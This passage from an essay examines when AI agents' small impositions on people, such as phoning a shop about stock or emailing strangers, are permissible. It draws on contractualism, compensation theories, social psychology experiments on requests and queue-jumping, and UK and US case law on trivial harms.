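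The ex ante and ex post views accept the same probabilities but disagree about whether to discount a person's complaint by how unlikely the harm was. On the ex ante view, the strongest complaint against allowing flights is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone who could never fly to see her family has a stronger complaint against a ban, so flying is permissible. On the ex post view, somebody under the flight path will almost certainly die, and that person's complaint counts in full. No passenger loses anything comparable if planes stay on the ground, so flying is wrong.

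The same reasoning applies to an ordinary driver. Ex ante views allow her to drive, since the risk to each pedestrian is tiny and a life without cars would be a real loss to many people. Ex post views focus on the people whom a general permission to drive will kill. Missing a pleasant Sunday outing matters far less than a death, so these views seem to forbid driving for that purpose.

Critics of ex post contractualism, such as Elizabeth Ashford, think this makes the view far too restrictive. Endörfer replies that the view objects only to foreseeable harm. He describes a harm as foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of about one in *n*, but also when the probability that at least one person suffers it is close to one. These descriptions aren't quite equivalent. The original river case fits the first, but its chance of producing a victim was only about 63 percent. The difference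 doesn't matter for planes, but it would matter to anyone writing the rule down.

His next reply covers cases where people die either way. If letting ambulances speed kills one person and making them obey the traffic rules kills two, the complaints are equally grave, so the number of deaths decides. This justifies rushing a patient to hospital, but not running a red light to deliver cold medicine. In cases like the fatal debris, where nothing comparable is at stake on the other side, Endörfer accepts the restrictive result. He says that perhaps we shouldn't route planes over homes or adopt speed rules that are almost certain to kill people. Readers who think the Sunday driver does nothing wrong will see this as a reason to reject the view.

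Ex ante and ex post contractualists have little to disagree about in the shop call, because the lost minutes are certain. Both compare a rule that lets agents phone shops about stock with a rule that doesn't. Since they are judging a general rule, the strongest complaint against allowing the calls comes from whoever would lose the most, who might be a lone shopkeeper losing a hundred minutes a day to fifty calls. That complaint is stronger than the complaint of a user who would lose ten minutes under a ban, although a user who saves ten minutes every day would lose more. A rule that limits the number of calls per shop would probably be harder to reject than either unlimited calls or a ban.

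A drawback of the ban on adding up complaints is that it can favor one person's small gain over a much larger total loss. Suppose an agent emails a question to a million strangers to save its user ten minutes, and each stranger loses twenty seconds. The strangers lose over 5,500 hours in total, but the user has the stronger complaint because complaints are compared one by one. A contractualist could answer that a general rule allowing such emails would let every user send them, so each stranger could expect far more than one. She could also use a principle that Endörfer takes from Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. In this case, the agent could have posted its question on a local forum instead.

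### Paying for what you do to people

Sune Holm also considers solving the paralysis problem by requiring compensation for every infringement. The driver may then set off without asking anyone, but she owes compensation to everyone she puts at risk.

The driver could pay each person for the risk itself, or she could pay only the people she injures. Holm compares this to the difference between buying a lottery ticket and offering to pay for it only if it wins. If the driver has to pay for every risk, she must find each pedestrian on her route and pay them a few cents. That seems about as paralysing as asking them all for consent, and Holm concludes that McCarthy's version of the strategy brings the paralysis problem back. Paying only for injuries is practical, and car insurance already works roughly that way. But then the driver pays nothing for imposing a risk that injures no one, even though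 imposing it was supposed to infringe a right.

In Endörfer's original version of the flight-path case, an Amish farmer called Jeb loses an arm to falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. A scheme that pays for harm gives Jeb $500,000 and his uninjured neighbours nothing. A scheme that pays for risk gives fifty cents to each of the ten million people under the flight paths, including Jeb. Both schemes have an expected total payout of $5 million, or fifty cents per person.

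An ex ante contractualist therefore seems to have no reason to prefer the first scheme. If the second scheme paid each person a dollar, a risk-neutral person would choose it. Telling Jeb afterwards that his dollar settles the matter would be callous, so Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

One reply is that everyone would still have a duty to help Jeb. But if that duty required people to replace the $500,000, the ex post view would permit flying too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. If people only had to get Jeb to hospital, he would still be missing an arm and have no income.

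Another reply is that most people are risk-averse and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that they would give it up for a large enough sum, such as $10,000 each, and that contractualists can't object to the total cost because they don't add up burdens. At $10,000 each, the total would be $100 billion. If 100 million passengers shared it equally, each would pay $1,000 instead of an expected five cents and could reasonably complain. But hardly anyone would insist on $10,000 to give up insurance against a one-in-a-million risk. If a few dollars are enough, the extra cost to each passenger is small and Endörfer's objection still holds.

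Ex post contractualism does better here because it allows an activity to go ahead as long as victims receive enough to make up for their losses. Victims who are compensated this way no longer have the strongest complaint. This makes the view less restrictive than its critics suppose, but only for losses that money can repair. The permission also depends on whether someone will actually pay.

But payment can't justify everything. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone aim a revolver with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, provided they pay for any injury. The rule is unacceptable even if the payment fully makes up for the wound. In his view, this is because people can object to what is done to them as well as to its results, for instance because it stigmatises them or threatens their autonomy. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*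 raises a different challenge by rejecting the thesis that permissible infringements create duties to compensate, partly because the person who infringes a right may be blameless. A careful driver whose brakes fail without warning might be an example.

For the shop call, paying for the risk is the same as paying for the harm, because the loss is certain. The payment would be about fifty cents at the wage assumed earlier. Software makes tiny payments easier to send, which reduces Holm's practical problem for the payer, but less so for the person being paid. The twenty seconds the woman spent on the email are worth about eight cents at the same wage, and asking her where to send the money would take more of her time than the email did. Payment also doesn't settle the matter if a shopkeeper says "please don't call again", because an agent that kept calling and paying would be treating her refusal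 as a request for money.

### The rights of the person who imposes the risk

All these tests begin with the person at risk. Steigleder thinks we must also consider the rights of the person who imposes the risk, so he proposes two principles. The first is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. The second is that everyone has a right, within certain limits, to do things that put others at risk. When in doubt, he gives the first principle priority, because only the person imposing the risk can decide whether to act.

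He then divides risks into two groups. Risks to freedom, or F-risks, are those where a general ban would too heavily restrict the people who impose them, so imposing them is generally permissible. All other risks are risks to well-being, or W-risks, and imposing them is generally wrong without a special justification, such as the informed consent of the people affected.

A risk can qualify as an F-risk in two ways. The first applies when the harm normally won't occur if the person creating the risk takes precautions, and would be bearable if it did. A harm is bearable if it is moderate and passes quickly, if it is moderate compared with the burden of avoiding it, or if the person who caused it can and will make up for it almost completely. In Steigleder's example, a woman may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she is careful and could buy a new copy, but not if the book is a first edition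 that the author signed for the owner's grandfather. He thinks someone with a bad cold may also go out, even though she could well infect others, because having to isolate herself would be out of proportion to the harm.

The second way covers risks of death or serious injury to individuals that the person imposing them can control well enough to be confident that no harm will occur. This is how Steigleder justifies ordinary driving. Traffic rules make it possible in principle to drive carefully enough to avoid hitting any pedestrian who also follows them. A driver who stops paying attention on the same journey imposes a W-risk.

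He admits that the example is controversial. Brakes fail, and small children don't follow traffic rules, so even a very careful driver has only limited control. He can instead appeal to his justifications for W-risks, one of which allows a risky social practice if it is needed to prevent greater risks or to protect everyone's rights better overall, and if the community looks after the people the practice injures. That might justify ambulances and food deliveries, but it is harder to see how it would justify a drive for pleasure.

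The shop call doesn't fit either group, because both cover harms that may or may not happen, and the loss of two minutes is certain. Steigleder also says that an act with an F-risk mustn't infringe anyone's rights with certainty, so we would first have to settle whether the shopkeeper has a right against brief questions, which is the question we started with. His distinction gives a much clearer answer about the kettle. An agent may ask a shop to hold it without special justification if users normally turn up and the operator or user will actually pay the shop for the lost sale when they don't. Without that payment, the request would impose a W-risk unless the loss was minor for other reasons.

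### Who stands in for the agent

Most of these tests require substituting someone else for the AI agent as the imposer of risk. An agent can't be run over and has no shop to lose, and a ban on phone calls wouldn't deprive it of freedom in the sense these writers mean. The writers discuss people imposing risks on other people, so the substitutions that follow are inferences.

The normality test has the least need of a substitute, because it concerns the act and its possible outcomes. But its result depends on how we describe the act, and Smith acknowledges that harder cases would need a more principled way to do that. Suppose an agent is rude to one shopkeeper in ten thousand. If this happens only when a server fault scrambles its instructions, it looks like a toaster fire. If the software picks its words partly at random and rudeness is one of the possible results, it looks more like the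 revolver game, and making rudeness rarer wouldn't change the verdict. A user probably can't tell which is true. The operator has a better chance of finding out, so it makes more sense to apply the test to the operator.

Reciprocity requires a party who both imposes and bears risks. Under Fletcher's version the obvious candidate is the user, but she may live in another city and have no dealings with the shop except through the agent. *The Domain of Torts* argues that when someone seeks a purely private benefit, tort law makes them liable for harm from a nonreciprocal risk, however large the benefit. Ten minutes saved on a kettle looks like a private benefit, so on this account the user couldn't defend the call by showing that she gained more than the shop lost. Hansson's version counts many different risks across many people, so society could be the other party. But non-users would then have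 to get something comparable in return, which is doubtful for someone who never uses an agent but is repeatedly contacted by them.

Contractualism adapts more easily because the user is the one who would lose from a ban, so the agent doesn't need a complaint of its own. The non-user doesn't have to benefit either. Endörfer deliberately chose a case in which one group gets all the benefits of flying and the other gets only falling debris. The woman with the email is in Jeb's position, but her burden is much smaller. An ex ante contractualist could still allow the email if a ban would burden users more and there was no less intrusive way to get the answer.

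Steigleder's second principle can also protect the user, though less strongly than it protects a driver. If we banned driving, people couldn't get to work, but if we banned stock calls by software, most users would lose only convenience, because they could still make the calls themselves. A user who is deaf or has a severe stammer would lose much more, so the case for letting an agent phone on her behalf is stronger.

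Steigleder justifies risky social practices at the level of society, but only if everyone affected is better off in the protection of their rights. He rules out imposing risks on some people merely to increase other people's opportunities. An agent that relays emergency calls might meet this condition, but one that puts non-users at risk so that its users can shop faster would not.

Compensation could come from the user who asked for the kettle or the operator that built the service, and the operator is usually easier to find and more likely to have the money. Steigleder insists that an uninvolved third party must not end up paying for an ordinary F-risk. But where a practice benefits society as a whole, he wants a common insurance, with larger contributions from those who benefit more. A fund of this kind, paid for by operators and users, could reimburse a shop for a lost sale without the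 shopkeeper having to find out which user failed to collect the kettle.

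## How people handle small impositions in everyday life

People take small amounts of each other's time and space all day without a contract or a compensation fund. In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman described how they manage this. He thought each person has several "territories" that others should stay out of unless invited. Some are physical, such as the space around the body or a seat on a train. Others include a person's turn in a queue, the facts about themselves that they expect to control, and their right to decide who may start a conversation with them and when.

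This list explains why phoning the shopkeeper is easier to defend than accessing her inventory system without permission. The call enters only her conversational territory, which shops leave fairly open, while the system is a territory of information that she hasn't opened to anyone.

Goffman also described how people repair or avoid an intrusion. They may offer an excuse, explaining why the act was less bad than it looked ("I didn't see you there"), or an apology, accepting blame and siding with the rule they broke. They may also make a request beforehand, which lets the other person allow or refuse an act that would otherwise be a violation. The other person normally replies, if only with "that's all right", and the matter is closed.

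Even a request imposes on someone before he can consent to it. By the time a passer-by has heard "Excuse me, do you have the time?", the speaker has already interrupted him. The stock call had the same circularity, and people get around it by taking a few seconds without asking and using them to ask for the rest. This works well in speech, where the other person can shake his head after two words, but less well for the woman with the email, who has usually read the question before she knows that she didn't want it.

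These habits are also relevant to whether a trivial imposition wrongs someone very slightly or not at all. If a man steps on your foot in a crowded train and doesn't apologize, you would probably mind that more than the pain, which suggests that he has wronged you slightly. But Goffman was describing how people behave, which doesn't settle what they owe each other.

### The weight of a request

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson tried to say how much repair an act calls for in *Politeness* (1987). They assume that everyone wants to go about their business unimpeded and that a request threatens this. The weight of the threat is a sum:

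*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and hearer, which is low for close friends and high for strangers. *P* is the power the hearer has over the speaker, so asking your boss for something weighs more than asking your assistant. *R* is how much of an imposition the culture considers the demand to be. Each term takes a value between one and some small number.

We can apply this to the call and the email, using invented values from one to five. The shopkeeper doesn't know the caller but deals with strangers all day, so *D* might be 4. She has no power over the caller, so *P* is 1, and answering questions about stock is part of her job, so *R* is also 1. The total is 6. For the woman who receives the email, *D* is 5 and *P* is 1. Asking a private person to assess her local schools is a bigger favour, so *R* might be 3, which makes the total 9. The caller can therefore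 just ask whether the kettle is in stock, while the person writing the email ought to apologise for writing out of the blue and make it easy not to reply.

So the formula also rates the email as the greater imposition, but it does so through *R*, which is just a measure of what people already think of the demand. An operator would still have to find out what they think.

Critics have mostly objected to adding the terms together. Brown and Levinson themselves allowed that the relation might be more complicated than a sum. Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-nam Yang later tested the theory on people's choice of wording and found that the terms interact, with one mattering less when another is already high. Distance may also combine two separate factors, how much people like each other and how closely they are involved. Roger Brown and Albert Gilman (1989) applied the theory to four Shakespeare tragedies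 and found that characters spoke more politely to people they liked, while involvement made little difference.

Adding the scores is even less suitable for deciding when consent is needed. On the same five-point scale, asking a judge you have never met for the time scores 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, and asking your closest friend to lend you her car scores 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. People may well choose their words more carefully with the judge, but the lower total doesn't make it acceptable to take the friend's car without asking.

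The formula was meant only to predict wording. In the theory, people perform the lightest acts bluntly, hedge or hint as the weight grows, and past some point keep quiet. The thresholds therefore separate ways of asking, except for the highest, above which people don't ask and go without the favour.

### Going first at the photocopier

Psychologists have measured what people put up with by imposing on strangers and counting how many agree. The most famous study is *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter sat in a university library in New York and watched the copying machine. When someone was about to pay for copies, the experimenter asked to go first, with either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The experimenter asked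 120 people, using one of three wordings with each. The table shows how many agreed.

| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The second reason adds no information, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the form of a reason without considering its content, and that they start considering the content when the favour is bigger.

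This has become a staple of business advice, but the evidence for it is weak. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that the empty reason raised agreement to small favours by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of about 14 points. The table also offers many other comparisons that someone could have picked instead. The evidence that an empty reason works for small favours *and* fails for large ones is weaker still, with an estimate of 33 points and a standard error of 19.

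A partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), also found evidence against the original result. Experimenters approached people at copying machines and gave different reasons for their request. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the original result. People seem to have paid attention to the reasons. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which, as Gelman points out, is a much more modest claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

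The effect of size is much clearer. Across all the rows, 38 of 46 people (83 percent) granted the small favour and 22 of 74 (30 percent) granted the large one. The experimenters could choose whether to carry 5 pages or 20, but they couldn't choose how many the other person had, so someone with two pages to copy was always in the large-favour group. People with two pages may differ from people with forty in other ways, such as being in a hurry, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

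The experiment classed a favour as large or small by comparing it with the other person's own job. Five pages were a small favour to ask of someone with ten and a large one to ask of someone with three, although the machine took equally long over them. If people judge impositions this way, a fixed allowance of two minutes leaves out what they care about. The experimenters also approached nobody when there was already a line, so anyone who said yes gave up only their own time. A shopkeeper who chats to an agent while a customer waits at the till is giving up the customer's time as well.

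The same paper contains a less famous experiment that is closer to the woman with the email. Langer and colleagues mailed a pointless questionnaire to 80 people in Manhattan, half of them physicians. It asked, for example, whether the subway or the bus was more enjoyable. The cover letter had no letterhead, gave no purpose, and asked for replies to a post office box. Over a third of the people it reached (28 of 78) filled in the questionnaire and sent it back. The researchers were testing whether the letter's style mattered, and the evidence on that is thin. But since people will sometimes do a pointless chore for a stranger, getting plenty of helpful replies doesn't show an operator that its agents' requests were reasonable.

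### Asking for a seat

In the early 1970s the psychologist Stanley Milgram sent his students into the New York subway to ask strangers for their seats, and he later wrote up the results with John Sabini. According to *Excuse Me. May I Have Your Seat?* (Luo 2004), ten students worked in pairs, one asking and one observing, and each was responsible for 14 requests. In the basic version the student said only, "Excuse me. May I have your seat?" Of the 41 riders who heard this, 68 percent got up or moved over.

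The students also tried giving a bad reason, that they couldn't read their book standing up. In another version, the student first asked a partner, loudly enough for the rider to hear, whether it would be all right to ask someone for a seat. In both versions, only about 40 percent of riders let the student sit down. When the student handed over a written note instead, about half did.

On the subway, giving a poor reason worked less well than giving none, although an empty reason seemed to help at the copier. The simplest explanation is that riders who heard no reason assumed a good one. One of the students, Kathryn Krogh, felt so ill while asking that she later wondered whether people had got up because she looked sick. Riders couldn't assume that sickness was the reason when a student said she wanted to read a novel. This explanation fits Folkes's finding about sickness, but Milgram's students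 didn't ask riders what they had assumed.

The overheard conversation gave riders a few seconds' warning. If that is why fewer of them gave up their seats, some of the 68 percent agreed only because they couldn't think of a refusal in time. Their agreement would then be poor evidence that they didn't mind, and it would suggest that a real chance to refuse requires time to respond as well as a request phrased as a question. Alternatively, the odd conversation may have put people off. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and with about 140 requests spread over four versions, small differences between versions aren't meaningful.

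Luo and another reporter repeated the basic request in 2004, and 13 of 15 riders gave up their seats. A sample of 15 is too small to show much, but the original result doesn't appear to have been specific to 1972.

### Pushing into a queue

Milgram's students also took places without asking. In 1978 they pushed into 129 queues at ticket counters, betting shops and other places around New York, and Milgram and colleagues published the results in 1986. Dean describes the procedure in *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* The intruder stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone, and faced forward without waiting for an answer. He left after a minute, or sooner if somebody told him off.

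With a single intruder, somebody objected only about half the time, even counting dirty looks. With two intruders, who would delay everyone twice as long, somebody objected 91 percent of the time. The longer delay may not explain all of the difference, because the two conditions also used different queues. *Milgram's Drawing Power of Crowds*, which reconstructs the experiment from the students' reports, places 18 of the 23 two-intruder trials at the Grand Central ticket counter, where people had trains to catch and may have been angrier for that reason. The single-intruder trials took place at eight locations, and nearly half were in more relaxed queues, such as those for stamps or snow cones.

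In other trials, the students placed one or two accomplices directly behind the intruder, and these accomplices said nothing. With two accomplices and one intruder, objections fell to 5 percent, even though everyone further back lost as much time as before. Milgram and colleagues concluded that "cost alone cannot account for all our results". The person directly behind the intruder seems to be responsible for objecting, and if that person says nothing, the others seem to take the matter as settled.

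A later experiment at Grand Central shows the same thing more clearly. Schmitt, Dubé and Leclerc (1992) had someone join the queue in front of a passenger, either as an intruder or as an apparent friend of the person ahead. They ran 30 trials in each of four conditions, and *Milgram's Drawing Power of Crowds* reproduces the results. When nobody stood behind the passenger, 37 percent reacted to the intruder and 10 percent to the friend. When two of the experimenters' accomplices stood behind, 60 percent reacted to the intruder and 13 percent to the friend. The friend would have delayed the passenger just as long, but people accept that friends may join each other.

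People can also resent an intrusion that leaves them no worse off. In *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008) put queue-jumping scenarios to fans who were waiting overnight for good spots at a concert. The fans cared about the rule of first come, first served, and according to Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, they were as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people who have waited all night may be stricter than people in an ordinary queue. Psychology in Action's *Milgram's Other Work* reports that in the real queues Milgram studied, people ahead of the intruder protested less than those behind. Perhaps those ahead were annoyed too but didn't think it was worth protesting.

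This is a problem for a threshold measured in minutes. A passenger who spends an extra minute looking for her purse at the counter delays the queue as much as someone who cuts in, but nobody makes her leave the queue. People punish the person who cuts in for breaking a rule about turns. If they judge AI agents the same way, a short call that breaks a rule, such as one to a private number, might annoy them more than a long call that doesn't.

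Nobody objected in half of the queues, but this silence doesn't show consent. Dean lists some of Milgram's explanations, such as that people who step out to confront an intruder may lose their own place, and that a fight would delay everybody. People can put up with an intrusion for these reasons and still think it is wrong. An operator that counts complaints will therefore miss many of the people its agents have bothered.

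### Embarrassment, and someone to blame

The experimenters varied the size of the demand and the reason for it, and the subway students varied how much warning people had. Two other things might explain why people tolerate small impositions, but none of these experiments tested them.

People asking for a small favor can be visibly uncomfortable. Milgram found it almost impossible to ask a subway rider for a seat. When he did, he went pale and felt he had to look as if he needed it. His first volunteer had promised to make 20 requests but made only 14. Another former student, Maury Silver, turned so white that the rider jumped up and sat him down. Embarrassment may persuade the other person that the need is real, and it certainly limits how often people ask. A student who feels sick after each request won't make a thousand of them, but an agent can make its thousandth as easily as its first.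 If discomfort is what keeps small requests rare among people, an agent's operator has to replace it with an explicit limit.

People can also see who is imposing on them. A queue-jumper has to stand within reach of the people he has offended, and about a tenth of the time somebody physically removed him. Reputation can't explain why people respect the queue, because the people in a ticket queue will probably never meet again. *The Social Norms of Waiting in Line* (2018) treats this as a puzzle, since scholars usually attribute unwritten rules to close-knit groups that can punish offenders. Being able to object on the spot may be enough to maintain the rule. One of the subway students, Harold Takooshian, felt that he was deceiving people, so he gave riders a card afterwards explaining that they had been in an experiment, which is a repair in Goffman's sense.

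When software makes the call, the embarrassment is gone and it is harder to know whom to blame. The best evidence on how people respond comes from commercial calls. In *How Good Is AI at Twisting Arms?* (2025), James Choi and colleagues studied phone calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans. AI callers collected substantially less money than human callers. Handing the calls to humans after six days closed much of the gap, but borrowers who had first heard from the AI were still slightly behind on repayment a year later. The researchers suggest that a promise made to a machine may feel less binding. That would make sense if people keep small promises partly because letting somebody down would embarrass them.

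An earlier field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), tested whether customers respond differently when they know a caller is a chatbot. It covered sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A chatbot that didn't identify itself sold as much as skilled human staff and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by nearly 80 percent, although the script was otherwise the same. Customers became curt and thought the caller was less knowledgeable and less caring.

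The shopkeeper is a stranger to the caller, whereas the borrowers owed money and the customers already dealt with the company. Refusing a loan offer is also different from refusing to say whether a kettle is in stock, and the software is older than the agents that phone shops now. But if the effect carries over even partly, it weakens the defence from implied consent, because a shopkeeper who answers a voice she takes to be human hasn't shown that she would answer the same question from a machine. The operator also has a reason not to tell her, since more people will refuse if they are told.

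## What the law treats as too small to count

If a shopkeeper sues over an unwanted call that took two minutes of her time, a judge has to decide whether that is enough for a claim and give reasons that other judges can follow. Some judges ask whether the conduct was ordinary. Others have asked how much harm a claimant must show before a court will hear the case, and have mostly concluded that any real harm is enough. Regulators often avoid deciding how much harm is enough by requiring consent for a whole category of acts.

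### Ordinary contact

In English law, touching someone on purpose can be a battery however light the touch. Applied literally, this rule would create its own paralysis problem, since nobody could push through a crowded station without committing battery. Lord Justice Robert Goff explained how the law avoids this in *Collins v Wilcock* (1984). A policewoman wanted to question Ms Collins, whom she suspected of soliciting. Collins walked off, and the officer took hold of her arm without arresting her. Collins scratched the officer, and a magistrate convicted her of assaulting a police officer in the execution of her duty. The appeal court quashed the conviction because the officer had no power to hold her, so the grip was a battery.

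Goff said the law exempts contact that is "generally acceptable in the ordinary conduct of daily life". His examples included jostling in a supermarket and touching someone to get their attention. The exemption doesn't depend on force, so a commuter can bump a stranger harder than the officer gripped Collins without committing battery.

Judges had often justified everyday contact by implied consent, reasoning that people who go into crowds accept that they will be bumped. Goff preferred to treat such contact as a general exception to the rule against touching people without consent. In a later case, about a woman with a severe mental disability, he pointed out that some people cannot consent to anything, yet others may brush past them in the street. On his account, ordinary contact needs no consent, and a de minimis threshold applies the same principle to small effects.

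His standard also handles refusal better than a count of minutes does. A stranger may tap your sleeve to ask for directions, but if you plainly ignore him and he keeps tapping, he may go beyond what people generally accept. Goff declined to set a number of taps, but thought someone lost or distressed could surely try a second time. By the same reasoning, if the person who answers the stock call says "Please don't call again", the next call can be unacceptable even if it is just as short.

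Finding out what is generally acceptable is difficult. In *Wilson v Pringle*, as Judy Legal reproduces it, one schoolboy pulled a bag off another's shoulder and the other boy was hurt. The defendant argued that this was ordinary horseplay between classmates, which the injured boy had induced by breaking a school rule about how to carry bags. The injured boy asked for judgment without a trial, but the Court of Appeal held that the case needed one. So judging even a single tug on a bag can require evidence about the people involved and what they were doing.

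### Give and take between neighbours

Nuisance law, which protects people's use of their land from things like smoke and noise, combines a similar standard with a test of size. In *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), a man burned bricks on his land and his neighbour sued over the smoke. The court held that choosing a proper place on his land for the burning was no defence. Baron Bramwell contrasted the brick-making with everyday nuisances between neighbours, such as burning weeds or making noise during repairs. People may do what the common and ordinary use of land requires, if they do it with consideration. Bramwell called this a rule of "give and take, live and let live", because each neighbour gains from it as much as he loses and the annoyances are fairly trifling.

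Chief Baron Pollock, who dissented, doubted that anyone could define nuisance in a way that was both true of all cases and useful in deciding them, because too much depended on the place, the time and the manner. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless made the test much more definite in 2023 in *Fearn and others (Appellants) v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery*, a dispute about a viewing platform at the Tate Modern gallery in London. Visitors on the platform's south side could see directly into the claimants' flats.

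By a majority of three to two, the court found for the residents. Goudie (2023), in *Use of land*, and Francis Taylor Building's *Fearn v Tate [2023] UKSC 4* summarise the majority's principles, which a judge can apply as a series of questions:

1. Was the interference substantial by the standards of an ordinary person?
2. If so, was the defendant doing more than making a common and ordinary use of its land, given the character of the area?
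3. If the use was ordinary, did the defendant carry it out in a reasonable manner?

The residents lose unless the interference was substantial. It clearly was, because large numbers of visitors looked into their homes and many took photographs. New Square Chambers' *Fearn v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023) notes that the spread of smartphones made this intrusion worse and foreseeable.

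The answer to the second question depends a lot on how the Tate's use of its land is described. Looking out of a building is very ordinary, but Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, described the Tate as inviting the public to look out from a viewing gallery, which he called "a very particular and exceptional use of land". The Tate therefore failed the second question, and the third didn't arise.

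The trial judge had gone wrong by asking whether the platform was a *reasonable* use. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court allows appeal by residents in Tate Modern viewing platform privacy* reports that he thought it was, and that the residents had brought the trouble on themselves by buying flats with glass walls and could have lowered their blinds or put up net curtains. The majority replied that these points would matter only if the Tate's use had been ordinary. According to isurv's *Fearn and Others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery*, the residents did not have to protect themselves from an abnormal use of the land next door.

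The same reasoning applies to a shopkeeper who has never found the setting that stops automated calls. If calls from agents are an ordinary part of running a shop, we can expect her to look for the setting. Otherwise, the operator can't excuse the calls by saying she could have switched them off. Nuisance law wouldn't cover a two-minute phone call, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that we should decide whether a practice is ordinary before we ask what its targets could have done to avoid it.

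Under this test, whether a stock call is ordinary depends on which of two accurate descriptions we use. People have long phoned shops to ask about stock, so the call can be described as ordinary. But it can also be described as part of a newer activity, in which a company offers to phone any shop for anyone who types a question, much as the Tate was doing something different from a neighbour who glances out of a window.

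The answer may also change as more operators make such calls. It would be odd if a company could make its calls ordinary by making enough of them. The UK Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Coventry v Lawrence* (2014), a case about noise from a speedway stadium. It held that a judge may count the defendant's own activity as part of the character of the area, but only so far as the activity isn't itself a nuisance. The equivalent for agents would be to leave out calls that were unacceptable when operators began making them when judging what is ordinary, though someone would have to decide which calls those were.

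The two dissenting judges in the Tate case would have kept a broader test of reasonableness. Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court restates principles of private nuisance* (2023) quotes Lord Sales as denying that the test reduces to "a simple question whether the defendant's use is common and ordinary". Tanfield Chambers' *Fearn and others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* explains that he considered both the Tate's use of its land and living behind glass walls unusual, and wanted a test that could settle such conflicts fairly. This matters for new technology because a practice can be harmless and useful before it is common. The majority's test already protects harmless practices, since a court asks whether a use is ordinary only if the interference is substantial. For larger effects, though, the test favours what people already do.

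An operator could turn either version into a list for its agents. The list might allow an agent to phone a shop during opening hours, ask one question and hang up when told to. An agent could follow the list without judgment, but it couldn't work out by itself whether an item belongs there, because that depends on what people in a particular place accept and on how a judge would describe the act.

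### Whether one text message is enough

American courts have argued about whether an annoyance can be too small to sue over. In August 2016, John Salcedo's former lawyer texted him an offer of a ten percent discount. Salcedo sued under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, a federal statute that restricts automated calls. It lets people claim $500 for each unlawful message, or up to $1,500 if the sender broke the law knowingly. But to bring a case in federal court, a claimant needs "standing", which requires a concrete injury. In *Salcedo v Hanna* (2019), a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a single text wasn't a concrete injury. Public Citizen (2019), an advocacy group whose lawyers helped represent Salcedo, attached the judgment to its petition for a rehearing.

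The panel had to explain an earlier decision in which the court allowed a claim over a single junk fax. That fax had blocked the recipient's machine from receiving others for about a minute, whereas a phone still works while it receives a text. The judges compared the text to having someone briefly wave a flyer in your face on a busy sidewalk. They accepted that wasted time can be a concrete injury, but thought their precedents strongly suggested that the time lost must be "more than a few seconds". They also pointed to a provision requiring automated callers to release the line within five seconds of the other person hanging up, which they took to show that Congress didn't regard five seconds as a serious intrusion.

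Under this reasoning, the kettle call would probably count. It takes two minutes and keeps the shop's line busy, which makes it more like the fax than the text. The twenty seconds the woman spends on the email are harder to classify because the panel never said how many seconds are "a few".

The panel said it was asking what kind of injury this was, not measuring its size. Public Citizen replied that a minimum of more than a few seconds "is quantitative analysis on its face". Public Citizen seems right. The panel itself cited a Supreme Court footnote under which an "identifiable trifle" is enough, with examples that included a $1.50 poll tax. Public Citizen also warned in its petition that marketers would each treat the decision as permission to send one or two messages to innumerable phones. It makes little difference to the recipient whether thirty messages come from one sender or thirty.

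In *Drazen v Pinto* (2023), the full Eleventh Circuit overruled the panel's 2019 decision in *Salcedo*. All twelve judges agreed that one unwanted text is a concrete injury, including Judge Branch, who had written the *Salcedo* opinion. Customers had sued the web-hosting company GoDaddy over marketing calls and texts. A proposed settlement covered about 1.26 million people, roughly 91,000 of whom had received only a single text, and offered each person $35 in cash or a $150 voucher.

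The court compared the text with an older wrong, intruding on someone's privacy in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Judges had not treated two or three phone calls as bad enough for that. They required something closer to hounding. GoDaddy argued that one text therefore fell far short, but it conceded that a text every day for thirty days would be offensive enough. The court called this concession "the whole ballgame":

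> If thirty are enough, then are twenty-nine?

According to the court, one text and thirty differ in degree. Congress may decide how much harm is enough, provided the harm is similar in kind to one that courts have traditionally recognised.

The court held that Congress had already chosen a threshold, lower than the one for the older wrong, and that judges shouldn't replace it. A legislature could choose thirty. The month after *Drazen*, the Eleventh Circuit gave the same respect to a choice made by Florida's legislature in *Muccio v Global Motivation Inc* (2023). An operator that picks a number for its agents has no comparable authority over the people they contact.

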